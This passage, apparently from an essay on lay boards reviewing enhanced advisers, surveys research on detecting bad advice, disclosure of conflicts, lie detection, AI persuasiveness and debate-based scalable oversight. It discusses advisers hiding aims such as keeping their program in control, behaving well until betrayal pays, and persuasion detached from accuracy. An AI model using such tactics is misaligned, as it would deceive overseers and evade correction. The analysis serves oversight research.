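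Forming a view first doesn't seem to make people much better at telling good advice from bad. The board in the earlier example found bad plans 0.76 standard deviations more suspicious than good ones on average. That gap is about 0.8 for people in the ten datasets, about 0.6 in the first puzzle experiment, and about 0.8 when a second person breaks ties. These figures are rough because they come from averages over many tasks, but they suggest that forming a view first mostly affects how readily people object. Pay and feedback, by contrast, raised the gap from about 0.3 to 1.2.

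Board members who write down their own view before reading the recommendation will probably reject more bad plans, but they will also reject more good ones. Whether they should write their view first depends on the stakes.

### Knowing something the adviser doesn't

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes people who did notice when a score was wrong. They were call workers at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse and neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has helped them by searching public records about the family and calculating a risk score from 1 to 20. For the riskiest cases, a worker who doesn't want an investigation needs a supervisor's approval.

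For some time, a technical fault caused some of the record searches to return zeros, so the tool showed the wrong score for some families. Most of the scores were still equal or close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the workers used their experience and outside information to send cases for investigation despite low scores.

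The call workers could notice that a score didn't fit without finding the fault in the software, because they knew what the caller had said and could look up many of the records themselves. The successful bail judges had a similar advantage. Grundmann's version of preemption would allow both groups to use what they knew, because it lets laypeople count evidence they have reason to think the expert lacks.

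A board would have this advantage less often, since enhanced advisers could ask its members what they knew. But even a brilliant adviser can be wrong if someone gives her bad data. If a clerk enters a missing measurement as zero, a reviewer who knows the laboratory might realize that zero is impossible, while an adviser working from the file might not.

People may also be better at noticing errors in one direction than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but for violent offenses they were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones. If reviewers of technical plans behave similarly, they might examine an alarming estimate closely and accept a reassuring one that is just as wrong.

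### Jurors and peer reviewers

Jurors resemble a lay board more closely than any of these groups, because they listen to an expert's reasons and then decide. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?*, tested whether 248 people eligible for jury service would notice flaws in an expert's research. Everyone read about a trial in which an expert described his own study. The study was sound in one version and flawed in the other three. One flawed version had no control group, so there was nothing to compare the results with. Another had a confound, meaning that the groups differed in a second way that could explain the result. In the third, the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the result.

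The participants rated the sound study higher than the one without a control group, but not higher than either of the other two flawed studies, so they showed signs of noticing only one of the three flaws. They rated the evidence rather than voting on whether to reject it, so the results don't provide values for h and f.

Scientists who review journal papers should catch more errors than a lay board would, because they have much the same training as the people they review. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, papers that each contained nine planted major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29 percent, in the first paper.

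A lay reviewer of a technical plan would probably find a smaller share of such errors, so 29 percent is a rough ceiling. That ceiling doesn't apply to contradictions or impossible numbers, which take no special training to recognize. Rejecting a bad paper is also easier than finding everything wrong with it, since one serious error may be enough. But if a plan has only one serious error, the reviewer has to find that one.

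A group would do better than one reviewer, but how much better depends on whether its members miss the same errors. If each of twelve reviewers independently had a 29 percent chance of finding an error, at least one would find it 98 percent of the time. But suppose that none of the reviewers can recognize half of the errors, and each has a 57 percent chance of finding any one of the others. The average reviewer would still find about 29 percent of all the errors, but no number of reviewers could find more than half. No member of a lay board could find the errors that require an enhanced adviser's ability to recognize.

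### The measured rates compared

In the table, an error is obvious if a reviewer could confirm it from the material in front of her without special training. Reviewers did not reliably catch obvious errors more often than subtle ones. People rejected 20 percent of wrong answers to puzzles they could have checked with simple arithmetic, but 45 percent of wrong AI advice on tasks that often had no simple check. Whether people checked for themselves may have mattered more than how obvious the error was.

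In the studies that give both rates, the source was wrong about a quarter to half of the time. Reviewers who hardly ever see a bad plan may pay less attention, so a board with excellent advisers might not match these rates.

| Type of error | Study | Bad recommendations rejected (h) | Good recommendations rejected (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 20% | 7% |
| Obvious | Shaw and Nave, 30-second limit | 28% | 33% |
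| Obvious | Shaw and Nave, pay and feedback | 42% | 8% |
| Obvious | Goulas and colleagues, marks with a list of correct answers | No rate; about half of the error remained | Not measured |
| Visible to people with other information | De-Arteaga and colleagues, child welfare scores | Higher than f | Lower than h |
| Mostly subtle | *Beyond AI advice*, people see the advice | 45% | 18% |
| Mostly subtle | *Beyond AI advice*, second person breaks ties | 27% | 8% |
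| Subtle | Angelova and colleagues, bail decisions | No higher than f for nearly 70% of judges | No separate rate |
| Subtle | McAuliff and colleagues, flawed expert testimony | No rate; one flaw in three lowered ratings | Not measured |
| Subtle | Schroter and colleagues, planted errors in papers | 29% of the errors found | Not measured |

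## Catching divergent values: what lay reviewers can detect

The reviewers in those studies judged facts, predictions or the quality of someone's work, which an enhanced adviser would normally judge better than they could. A lay board seems better suited to detecting value divergence. Its members may not know how to build a safe AI system, but they know a good deal about what they want from one, and a plan that serves other aims is a bad plan for them however well the adviser designed it.

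### Citizens choose the aims, experts choose the means

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a division of labor of this kind in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012). Most people in a democracy have jobs and families and can't master the economics and law behind every policy, but Christiano argues that they are still in control if they choose the society's basic aims. These include what people value for its own sake, how they would trade those things off against each other, and limits on what the state may do. Experts, legislators and officials then work out how to achieve the aims.

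Christiano's main reason is that expertise matters less for choosing aims than for designing policy, because people come to understand their own values and interests by living their lives. He also argues that whoever controls the aims largely controls the society. And people's backgrounds have more influence on which aims they favor than on which scientific theories they accept, so being counted matters more to each person when the aims are chosen.

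If he is right, premise 3 of the case against the vote fails for disagreements about values. A reviewer who disputes an adviser's estimate is probably wrong, but she may well know better than the adviser whether she and her neighbors want the predicted outcome.

The arrangement works only if the experts faithfully pursue the aims they are given, which Christiano calls "a very big if." He thinks four things can help: shared aims and backgrounds, overlapping knowledge, competition between groups of experts, and sanctions such as loss of reputation. Overlapping knowledge works through intermediaries. A policy analyst, for example, knows enough economics to follow most of what an economist says and enough politics to explain it to a legislator, so each can check part of what the other claims.

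A board with enhanced advisers would have less help from translators, competition and sanctions. Yudkowsky and Soares want intelligence to rise slowly, which might produce some people of intermediate ability who could translate between the advisers and the board. But Christiano admits that translation loses content, sometimes the content a listener needs to choose between two theories. Competition and sanctions require rival experts with different aims and comparable ability, and a single enhancement program might not supply them.

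### Choices of value inside technical findings

Aims and means are also hard to separate. Christiano makes experts responsible for finding out which trade-offs are unavoidable. In his example, economists estimate whether a higher minimum wage increases unemployment, and by how much, and citizens decide whether the higher pay is worth the lost jobs. The division is easy in this example, but advisers rarely state their estimates and value judgments separately when they recommend a policy.

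Suppose an adviser expects a plan to cause 10,000 deaths this decade and prevent a million deaths 500 years from now. If the analysis discounts future lives by 1 percent a year, the million count as about 6,900 today, and the plan does more harm than good. With no discounting, the plan prevents a hundred times as many deaths as it causes. The discount rate might appear in an appendix beside component failure rates, where it would look like another technical figure. The adviser could truthfully report that the plan's expected benefits exceed its expected harms. A board that deferred to her on the facts would also adopt a view about what people owe to distant generations without discussing it.

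She could do this without being devious. Someone who finds it obvious that all lives count equally whenever they occur may regard zero as the correct discount rate. The same thing can happen when she decides how small a risk must be before she calls a system safe. It can also happen when she decides which alternatives are realistic enough to mention, and nobody asks her to defend rejecting the ones she leaves out.

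### What the reviewer would have to see

How much a vote can do depends on what the divergence looks like from the board's side.

An adviser may state an aim that the reviewer rejects. If an adviser writes in a plan that the system should be willing to risk the lives of people now living for the sake of a much larger future population, a board member can vote against the plan without knowing any engineering, as long as she reads that page and doesn't defer to the adviser on it. A vote should catch most such cases.

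A plan may instead serve an aim everyone shares but have a side effect that the adviser doesn't mind. For example, a plan to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI system might involve reading everyone's private messages. A reviewer can catch this if the plan describes the effect in terms she recognizes. Christiano argues that groups within a society have local insight into their own problems that outsiders lack, which suggests that a varied board would recognize more side effects than a uniform one. But if the effect emerges only after a long chain of technical consequences, the reviewer is no better able to see it than to see a gross error.

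Divergent values are hardest to catch when a plausible recommendation serves a hidden aim. Suppose five plans would all work, and the adviser recommends the one that leaves her own program in permanent control of the computers. Her technical reasons are sound, and everything in the document is true. To object, a reviewer would have to know about the other four plans or suspect her motive. Even a board that evaluated the plan perfectly might approve it, because the plan is better than nothing and vetoing it wouldn't put a better one in its place.

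### Warning people about a conflict of interest

One remedy for hidden aims is to make advisers disclose them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people who receive these disclosures discount the advice enough. Daylian Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment. Some of the 147 student participants estimated the value of coins in a jar after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Others acted as advisers, who examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

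The experimenters always paid the estimators for accuracy. They paid one group of advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, but paid the other advisers more when the estimator guessed high. In half of the groups with this conflict of interest, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion disclosing the incentive.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, since people tended to underestimate the coins. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. The experimenters also paid advisers for accurate private estimates, which show how far each one exaggerated. Suggestions exceeded the advisers' own estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was undisclosed and by more than $7 when it was disclosed. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount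 they expect, or may feel freer to mislead people who have been warned.

Cain and colleagues concluded that people generally don't discount biased advice as much as they should, even when they know about the bias. Another experiment, which Cain ran with Moore on 112 students, suggests why. They asked the students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting a figure 50 percent too high or too low. They warned some students that the figure came from someone trying to make them answer too high, or too low. The students' answers still shifted strongly toward the suggested figures, and the warnings had no significant effect.

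*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further studies of when disclosure backfires. In a direct replication, listed under that paper in FORRT's replication database, Sah (2019) found little or no evidence that disclosure made people's estimates higher or less accurate, or that it made them discount the advice more. It therefore looks doubtful that a warning leaves people worse off, but the claim that it does little to protect them has held up better.

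Some experimenters have found that disclosing conflicts of interest works. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that most of those experiments made lying unrealistically obvious. In one, the advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and many gave figures outside it. Feedback often exposed the lie, so a disclosed conflict looked damning in the next round. In another, estimators could choose to impose sanctions, and the system automatically punished anyone who had lied. When advisers know the value only to within a wide range, a biased adviser can always claim that she believed the figure she gave.

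She may be right about that. Cain and Banker think that most doctors with conflicts of interest, including many who overprescribed opioids, sincerely believe in the treatments they recommend. An enhanced adviser whose program would gain power from a plan might likewise believe, after honest reflection, that the plan is best, and reviewers looking for signs of dishonesty would then find none.

Social pressure can also make advice hard to reject. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest felt pressure to follow the advice anyway, because refusing would have looked like an accusation. They complied less when they could refuse without the adviser noticing. Board members who vote in front of their advisers would presumably feel some of the same pressure.

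Outside the laboratory, disclosure laws have had mixed effects. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), a Massachusetts law requiring disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs. A federal disclosure law had little effect on average payments but led companies to pay more to fewer doctors.

### Advice that customers can't check afterwards

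Buyers face a version of this problem with what economists call credence goods. The seller can diagnose what the buyer needs, but the buyer can't verify that the recommendation was right (Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Health care and repairs are the usual examples. A patient whose tooth feels fine after a filling doesn't know whether it would have felt fine without one.

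Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists. The Journalist's Resource describes him as a man in his twenties with a recent X-ray and one superficial cavity, for which Swiss guidelines recommend normal brushing and another check after a year. Twenty-eight percent of the dentists recommended unnecessary treatment.

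In a 2017 working paper on the same experiment, Gottschalk and colleagues report that dentists who could offer an early appointment, and so presumably had gaps in their schedules, recommended unnecessary treatment significantly more often. This suggests that money was part of the reason, whether or not the dentists were aware of it, though some of those who recommended treatment may have judged the tooth differently.

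Balafoutas and colleagues (2013) found in a field experiment that Athens taxi drivers took longer detours when passengers seemed not to know the city. The passengers' lack of knowledge both hid the bad service and encouraged it. A board's dependence on its advisers could have the same effect, since the advisers would know which parts of a plan nobody on the board could follow.

The researchers could recognize the bad advice because they could compare it with dental guidelines in one case and the best route in the other. An ordinary patient could get a second opinion. If dentists err independently, there is about an 8 percent chance that two in a row recommend the unnecessary filling and a 40 percent chance that they disagree, which would at least put the patient on guard. But a second opinion exposes only aims that the two advisers don't share. If every dentist in town had empty appointments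 to fill, the patient might hear the same advice twice.

### Telling who is lying

Most people are poor at judging the adviser, which reviewers might hope to do instead of judging the advice. A 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying. The participants were right 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They identified 47 percent of the lies and mistook 39 percent of the true statements for lies.

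If a board vetoed plans on this basis, it would block 47 percent of dishonest plans (h) and 39 percent of honest ones (f). With 5 percent of recommendations dishonest, the veto would be worthwhile only if a dishonest plan did at least about 16 times as much harm as an honest one did good, compared with 6.3 times for the board in the earlier example. In most of these experiments, though, people judged strangers and had nothing to check their statements against, while a board would have documents and years of acquaintance.

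*Deception Chess*, a LessWrong post, describes an informal trial that comes closer to a board's position. A player called Alex faced a chess program with advice from three somewhat stronger players. One wanted him to win and two wanted him to lose, but he didn't know which. He won, but afterwards he thought it 70 percent likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

That liar had planned to earn Alex's trust with almost entirely good advice and betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he could. At one point he talked Alex out of the honest adviser's move by inventing a danger to the queen. Computer analysis later showed the danger was real, so his lie had saved Alex from a blunder. Late in the game, the honest adviser recommended giving up a pawn for a simple win, and Alex refused because it looked like a trick.

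Alex thought he had done well because he judged the moves rather than the people suggesting them. He found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to find good ones himself, and he avoided risky positions whoever recommended them. A cautious board could do the same, but it would sometimes reject a risky proposal that would have worked, like the winning pawn sacrifice.

In a second game, a beginner took advice from three much stronger players, two of whom were lying, and lost. Short of time, he captured a piece on one liar's advice while the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder. He said afterwards that he had been sure this liar was lying. When he learned there were two liars, he also named the other correctly.

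So Alex won despite trusting the wrong person, and the beginner lost despite knowing whom to distrust. Two hurried games can't establish much, especially since the beginner also struggled with chess notation, and the organizer never ran a third. But they suggest that spotting a dishonest adviser is of limited use to someone who can't evaluate the alternatives. Both players also had an honest expert arguing against the liars, while a board whose advisers all shared a hidden aim would have no such expert.

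The liar's plan to behave well until it mattered also limits what a track record can show. A board would see the same hundred good recommendations from a faithful adviser as from one waiting to mislead it on the hundred-and-first.

### Advisers who are good at winning approval

If a board questions its adviser at length and ends up convinced, that seems to be some evidence that the plan serves the board's aims. The strength of that evidence depends on whether a bad plan would have been harder to defend.

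Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied persuaders of very different ability. They asked people how much they agreed with a position on UK policy. Each person then exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human who argued for it, usually for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. When people could give their own money to a charity, AI raised average donations by about 21 pence out of a possible pound, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

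Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. Suppose all twelve members of a board oppose a plan, and each independently has a 48 percent chance of changing sides. A majority will then support the plan about one time in three. With a 34 percent chance each, that happens about 7 times in 100. Board members with a serious decision to make would probably be harder to persuade than paid survey participants, but their advisers would have far longer than 14 minutes.

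The most important finding for a board is that accuracy had little to do with persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

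An enhanced adviser wouldn't necessarily have the AI systems' advantage. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to the length and speed of human writing, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An enhanced adviser would also be limited to roughly human speed in conversation, but she could still prepare three hundred pages in advance, with more claims than any board could check.

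Suppose an adviser is so persuasive that the board approves 95 percent of her good plans and 90 percent of her bad ones. If 95 percent of her plans are good, the board's approval raises the probability that a plan is good from 95 percent to only 95.3 percent.

Waiting helps somewhat. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A board that voted again after half a year would be less influenced by the original presentation. It might also have forgotten some good arguments, so a change of mind then wouldn't show that the plan was bad.

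### When divergence might be insight

If there are moral truths, people with better judgment might see some that others miss, so a gap between the adviser's aims and the board's shouldn't always count against the adviser, as it has so far. In the eighteenth century, many people accepted slavery. A board of slaveholders would have thought an adviser who recommended abolition had alien values, and would have vetoed the recommendation. If enhancement improves moral judgment at all, some of the recommendations that a board sees as divergent will also be morally right, and blocking them will do serious harm.

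But the board couldn't tell such insight from drift, a gradual change in the adviser's values that isn't a response to anything true. The adviser who thinks it worth endangering everyone alive for the sake of a vastly larger future population may have understood something about the value of future lives that most people can't grasp, or her concern for the people around her may have faded as her abilities grew. Either way, she would be sincere and have arguments that nobody on the board could refute. Agreement from other advisers wouldn't settle it, since the same enhancement could have changed them all, and given McGrath's objection, the board has no uncontroversial test.

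Self-interest is one clue that an adviser's values have diverged, so lay reviewers have reason to be suspicious of a moral discovery that would put the adviser's program in charge. But that clue doesn't help with this adviser, because she would be risking her own life along with everyone else's.

If the board can't tell insight from drift, it will reject both at the same rate, like the board that drew lots. The break-even ratio is then (1 − p)/p, where p is now the share of morally surprising recommendations that come from drift. If half of them do, the veto is worthwhile whenever a case of drift would do more harm than a case of insight would do good. If only one in five does, the harm has to be more than four times as great as the good. Nobody knows p, so the board's inability to tell the two apart isn't a general argument for rejecting whatever shocks it.

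The board can consider what would happen if it were wrong. Approving a plan that risks everyone's life on a mistaken moral view could be irreversible, whereas if the board rejected the plan, the adviser could propose it again if more people came to share her view. If she recommends legal protection for some kind of animal that people now treat as property, the board could approve it for ten years and then reconsider, so it would do much less harm if her values had drifted. But delay can also do harm in cases like this. Enslaved people suffered for every year in which others remained unconvinced that slavery was wrong, and they would have had no seat on the board.

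## Making reviewers more likely to find the rare bad recommendation

A board with excellent advisers might see only one bad plan in a hundred. Its members would spend almost all their reviewing time on plans that have no serious flaws, and could reasonably start to check less carefully.

### Why reviewers check less as advice improves

According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, organizations have to pay people much more to keep checking an AI system's work as the system becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. An organization may then delay adopting a better system, use it unchecked and accept occasional failures, or choose a worse one to keep people alert. The reasoning depends on how rarely the adviser is wrong, so it applies to human advisers too.

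Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, a reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which nobody else can observe. In the simplest case, she finds the error in a bad recommendation with probability e, and the effort costs her e²/2, so each extra bit of care costs more than the last. If a share p of recommendations are bad, the final result is wrong with probability p(1 − e). A reviewer who earns R for each correct result therefore expects

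R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2.

The derivative with respect to e is pR − e, so she does best by choosing e = pR. To get an effort of 0.5, the board has to set R at 10 when 5 percent of plans are bad, 50 when 1 percent are, and 500 when 0.1 percent are.

Nearly all of this money rewards the reviewer for the adviser's work. When p is 1 percent and R is 50, a reviewer who approves every plan unread earns 49.50 per plan on average. One who makes an effort of 0.5 earns 49.75, before subtracting the 0.125 that the effort costs her. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find the same kind of free-riding in a model of investment, where better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks.

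Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p. Paying only for results that pass a random spot check doesn't avoid this. With more elaborate rules, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy or for agreeing with other reviewers, pay might grow more slowly, but it still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

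Their proof requires one pay rule to work at every error rate, so it does not rule out a rule designed for a board that knows p roughly. If p is 1 percent, the board could pay 82 for each run of 100 plans in which no bad plan gets through. A reviewer who chose one level of effort for the whole run would again choose 0.5, and the board would pay only about 0.5 per plan. But at one plan a week, a run would take about two years, and if p were 0.1 percent, a run of 1,000 plans would take 19 years. A reviewer who learned halfway through that she had missed a bad plan would also have no reason to check the rest of that run.

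R can be something other than money, since a board member may care about her reputation or about surviving a disaster that a bad plan could cause. Someone with enough at stake will check carefully even when p is small. But on a board of twelve, each member can also hope that one of the others will find the error.

Evidence on whether paying reviewers helps is mixed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told half of their 192 participants about a £6 bonus for questioning an AI system well, and found no significant effect on accuracy. The test was weak because the bonus depended on whether another AI system improved by imitating the participant, and nobody earned it. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, combining pay for each correct answer with immediate feedback helped people reject wrong answers.

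Reviewers may also stop checking altogether when bad plans are rare. Suppose an hour of checking costs a reviewer the equivalent of $50 and gives her a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw in a bad plan, and finding it is worth $20,000 to her. The first hour is worth $100 to her if 5 percent of plans are bad, but only $20 if 1 percent are. If later hours find less than the first, she won't check at all when 1 percent are bad. At 2.5 percent the hour is worth what it costs, so a slightly better reviewer would check and a slightly worse one wouldn't. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that small differences in checking ability can sharply change how people work, even if nobody is biased or misinformed.

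The formula e = pR uses the error rate that reviewers believe to be true, so someone who thinks the advisers' errors are a tenth as common as they are will make a tenth of the effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how such misjudgments determine whether a better AI system leads to better results.

Lack of practice makes this worse. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who keep up a skill by working through an AI system's failures and lose it when they leave cases to the system. If working through one failure restores ten times as much skill as skipping one case erodes, they must work through about 67 percent of cases themselves to maintain their skill when the system fails 5 percent of the time, and about 91 percent when it fails 1 percent of the time.

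A board can save effort if it knows where its advisers are likely to go wrong. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summary, Bastani and Cachon favor systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If p is 1 percent overall but all the bad plans fall within a recognizable tenth of the plans, 10 percent of that group is bad. The board then needs an R of only 5 for that group, and its members can skim the rest. But an adviser who knows which plans they skim could put a bad one among them.

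### Paying for planted flaws

A *seeded error* is a flaw that someone plants to test whether reviewers find it. Yin and colleagues propose seeding a known share of cases and paying a bonus for each planted flaw that a reviewer finds. In their simple case, if 5 percent of plans contain a seeded error and the bonus is 10, a reviewer who makes effort e expects to earn 0.05 × 10 × e, or 0.5e. She therefore chooses an effort of 0.5 whatever p is, and the board pays an average of 0.25 per plan. If she can't tell which plans are seeded, she makes the same effort on the unseeded ones.

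Seeding flawed plans also avoids the problem of finding out which plans were bad, because whoever planted the flaw already knows the answer. If 1 percent of the advisers' plans are bad, about five of every six flawed plans that reach the reviewers will be seeded, so reviewers will get far more practice than they would without seeding.

The board would have to adapt the scheme, because Yin and colleagues model people who correct an AI system's answers and face no penalty for false alarms. Paying for every vote against a seeded plan would encourage members to vote against everything, so the board should pay only when a reviewer identifies the flaw. Someone outside the board would also need a sealed list of the seeded plans, so they could stop any that the board approved.

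### Making flaws that resemble the adviser's own

When advisers judge better than reviewers, the hard part is producing flawed plans to seed. Yin and colleagues suggest altering correct work or reusing real past errors. If altered work looks artificial, reviewers may learn to recognize it and check only those plans. But reviewers who suspect that a plan is seeded, without ever being certain, still have a reason to check the others.

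A clerk could plant mistakes for board members to find, such as changing milliwatts to watts, reversing two columns in a table, or removing the control group from an experiment. This would give them a reason to read every page. But an enhanced adviser's worst mistake might be a false assumption about how an AI system will behave in a new situation. No layperson could write a convincing assumption of this kind to plant, and only another enhanced adviser could recognize it as false.

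No bonus would help reviewers find errors they can't recognize. Yin and colleagues assume that full effort finds every error. If board members can't recognize half of the advisers' real errors, an effort of 0.5 will find 50 percent of the errors the clerk planted but only 25 percent of the real ones. The board would then overestimate how many real errors its review finds.

Past errors are more realistic, but there would be few of them. If 1 percent of plans are bad, a thousand plans contain about ten, and the board can reuse only those that somebody eventually recognized, which are probably the easier ones to spot. The board could also use plans that advisers withdrew after rechecking their own work, since some would contain mistakes that no layperson had noticed. It should save early drafts for this reason. It would need to disguise reused plans or give them to new members, because existing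 members might remember what was wrong.

A rival adviser could plant subtler flaws than any clerk could. But she might share the first adviser's blind spots, and then she would not think to plant the errors they both make. She would also get regular practice at writing plans that deceive the board and learn which deceptions succeed.

Flaws that reflect an adviser's different values are harder still to plant. Someone could lower the discount rate in an appendix, or delete the alternative that leaves the public in control of the computers, and see whether anyone on the board objects. Both tests seem worth running. But members with different moral views may disagree about whether a lower discount rate is a flaw at all, as they wouldn't about a wrong unit, so the board would first have to agree on what counts as a flaw. A planted flaw also can't reproduce an adviser who sincerely believes in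 her aims and has spent years thinking about how to defend them.

### A rival who argues against the plan

A rival adviser could instead look for flaws on the board's behalf. Researchers have tested a version of this called debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. They hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with a single adviser, whom they assign to argue for the wrong answer about half the time.

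In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people who had read a story debated hard questions about it in front of judges who hadn't. The judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate between people and 74 percent after hearing one person. With AI advisers, debate did no better than a single adviser: judges were right 78 percent of the time after a debate and 80 percent after hearing one adviser. The AI debaters quoted the story much less than people did and were worse at answering each other's arguments. In 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported that people judging AI debates were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people without advisers.

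In both experiments the debaters had information the judges lacked, so debate could help simply by revealing it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the text. A board can already see the whole plan and mainly lacks the ability to assess it.

Two later experiments used factual claims that are hard for non-experts to judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were skeptics. Debate raised their accuracy from 63 to 70 percent, while a single adviser left it at about 60. People with a single adviser rejected about 37 percent of the wrong answers and 16 percent of the right ones.

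In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had participants judge claims about little-known science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while a single adviser left it close to 50. Debate corrected some mistakes, but participants still did only slightly better than guessing.

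Board members should weigh the debate against the adviser's record, which is already strong evidence for her plan. Suppose they instead side with whoever wins the debate, and this makes them right 70 percent of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. They would reject 70 percent of bad plans and 30 percent of good ones. If 5 percent of plans are bad, the break-even ratio is then about 8, higher than the 6.3 for the board in the earlier example. If they demanded stronger arguments before voting no, so that they rejected only 10 percent of good plans, they would catch about 41 percent of bad ones, compared with that board's 30 percent.

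Recchia and colleagues tested people who knew that their adviser was usually right. Each participant answered four questions about law, medicine or the grammar of an invented language after talking to an AI system whose initial answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half of the participants first read the system's arguments for both possible answers, and they were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others. That difference could be due to chance, and everyone would have scored 75 percent by always deferring to the system's initial answer. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the system was wrong, but also less willing to follow it in general, so they rejected some of its correct answers too.

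Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the system's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the system had switched to the right answer and stuck to it. In 40 others, participants caught the system contradicting itself, or worked out the answer by questioning the system in several ways. A board can question its advisers in the same way, though an enhanced adviser would presumably contradict herself less often.

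### What a critic has to offer

In most of these experiments the debaters had to argue for the side they were given, but Elasky and colleagues let the critic decide whether to agree with a proposed answer. Their judges were AI systems weaker than the ones giving the answers, and the tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles whose answers the researchers could check. With three of the five pairs of systems they tried, adding a critic lowered the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. A board would want the same result, a higher h with almost no change in f.

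With the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims rather than treating them as mere testimony. They call this a hypothesis, because five pairs are too few to establish it. An enhanced rival would probably meet the first condition easily. To meet the second, she would have to give the board something it could check, such as two pages with incompatible units or a test that would make the system fail in front of the members.

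A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A board could therefore ask for one written critique and skip the rebuttals, which would give the more persuasive adviser more chances to win.

The weakest judges may do better when advisers collaborate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest AI judges' results by about 6 percent but made the stronger judges slightly worse. A lay board is presumably closer to the weakest judges. But if two advisers who both want more power for their program settle their differences, the board may never hear the most important objection.

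Members should probably vote after hearing the advisers but before discussing the plan. In a study by Carro and colleagues, a majority vote of people's separate judgments after a debate was right 62.5 percent of the time, up from 43 percent before the debate. Weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65 percent. A discussion of 3 to 10 minutes added nothing to what people had gained from the debate.

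### Rivals with the same blind spots

A critic who is free to agree with the first adviser will miss the mistakes they would both make. Suppose 1 percent of plans are bad, and a critic trained elsewhere objects to 90 percent of the bad plans and 2 percent of the good ones. About 31 percent of her objections are then correct. If she instead shares the adviser's training, and half of the bad plans come from such shared mistakes, she objects to only 45 percent of the bad plans, and about 19 percent of her objections are correct.

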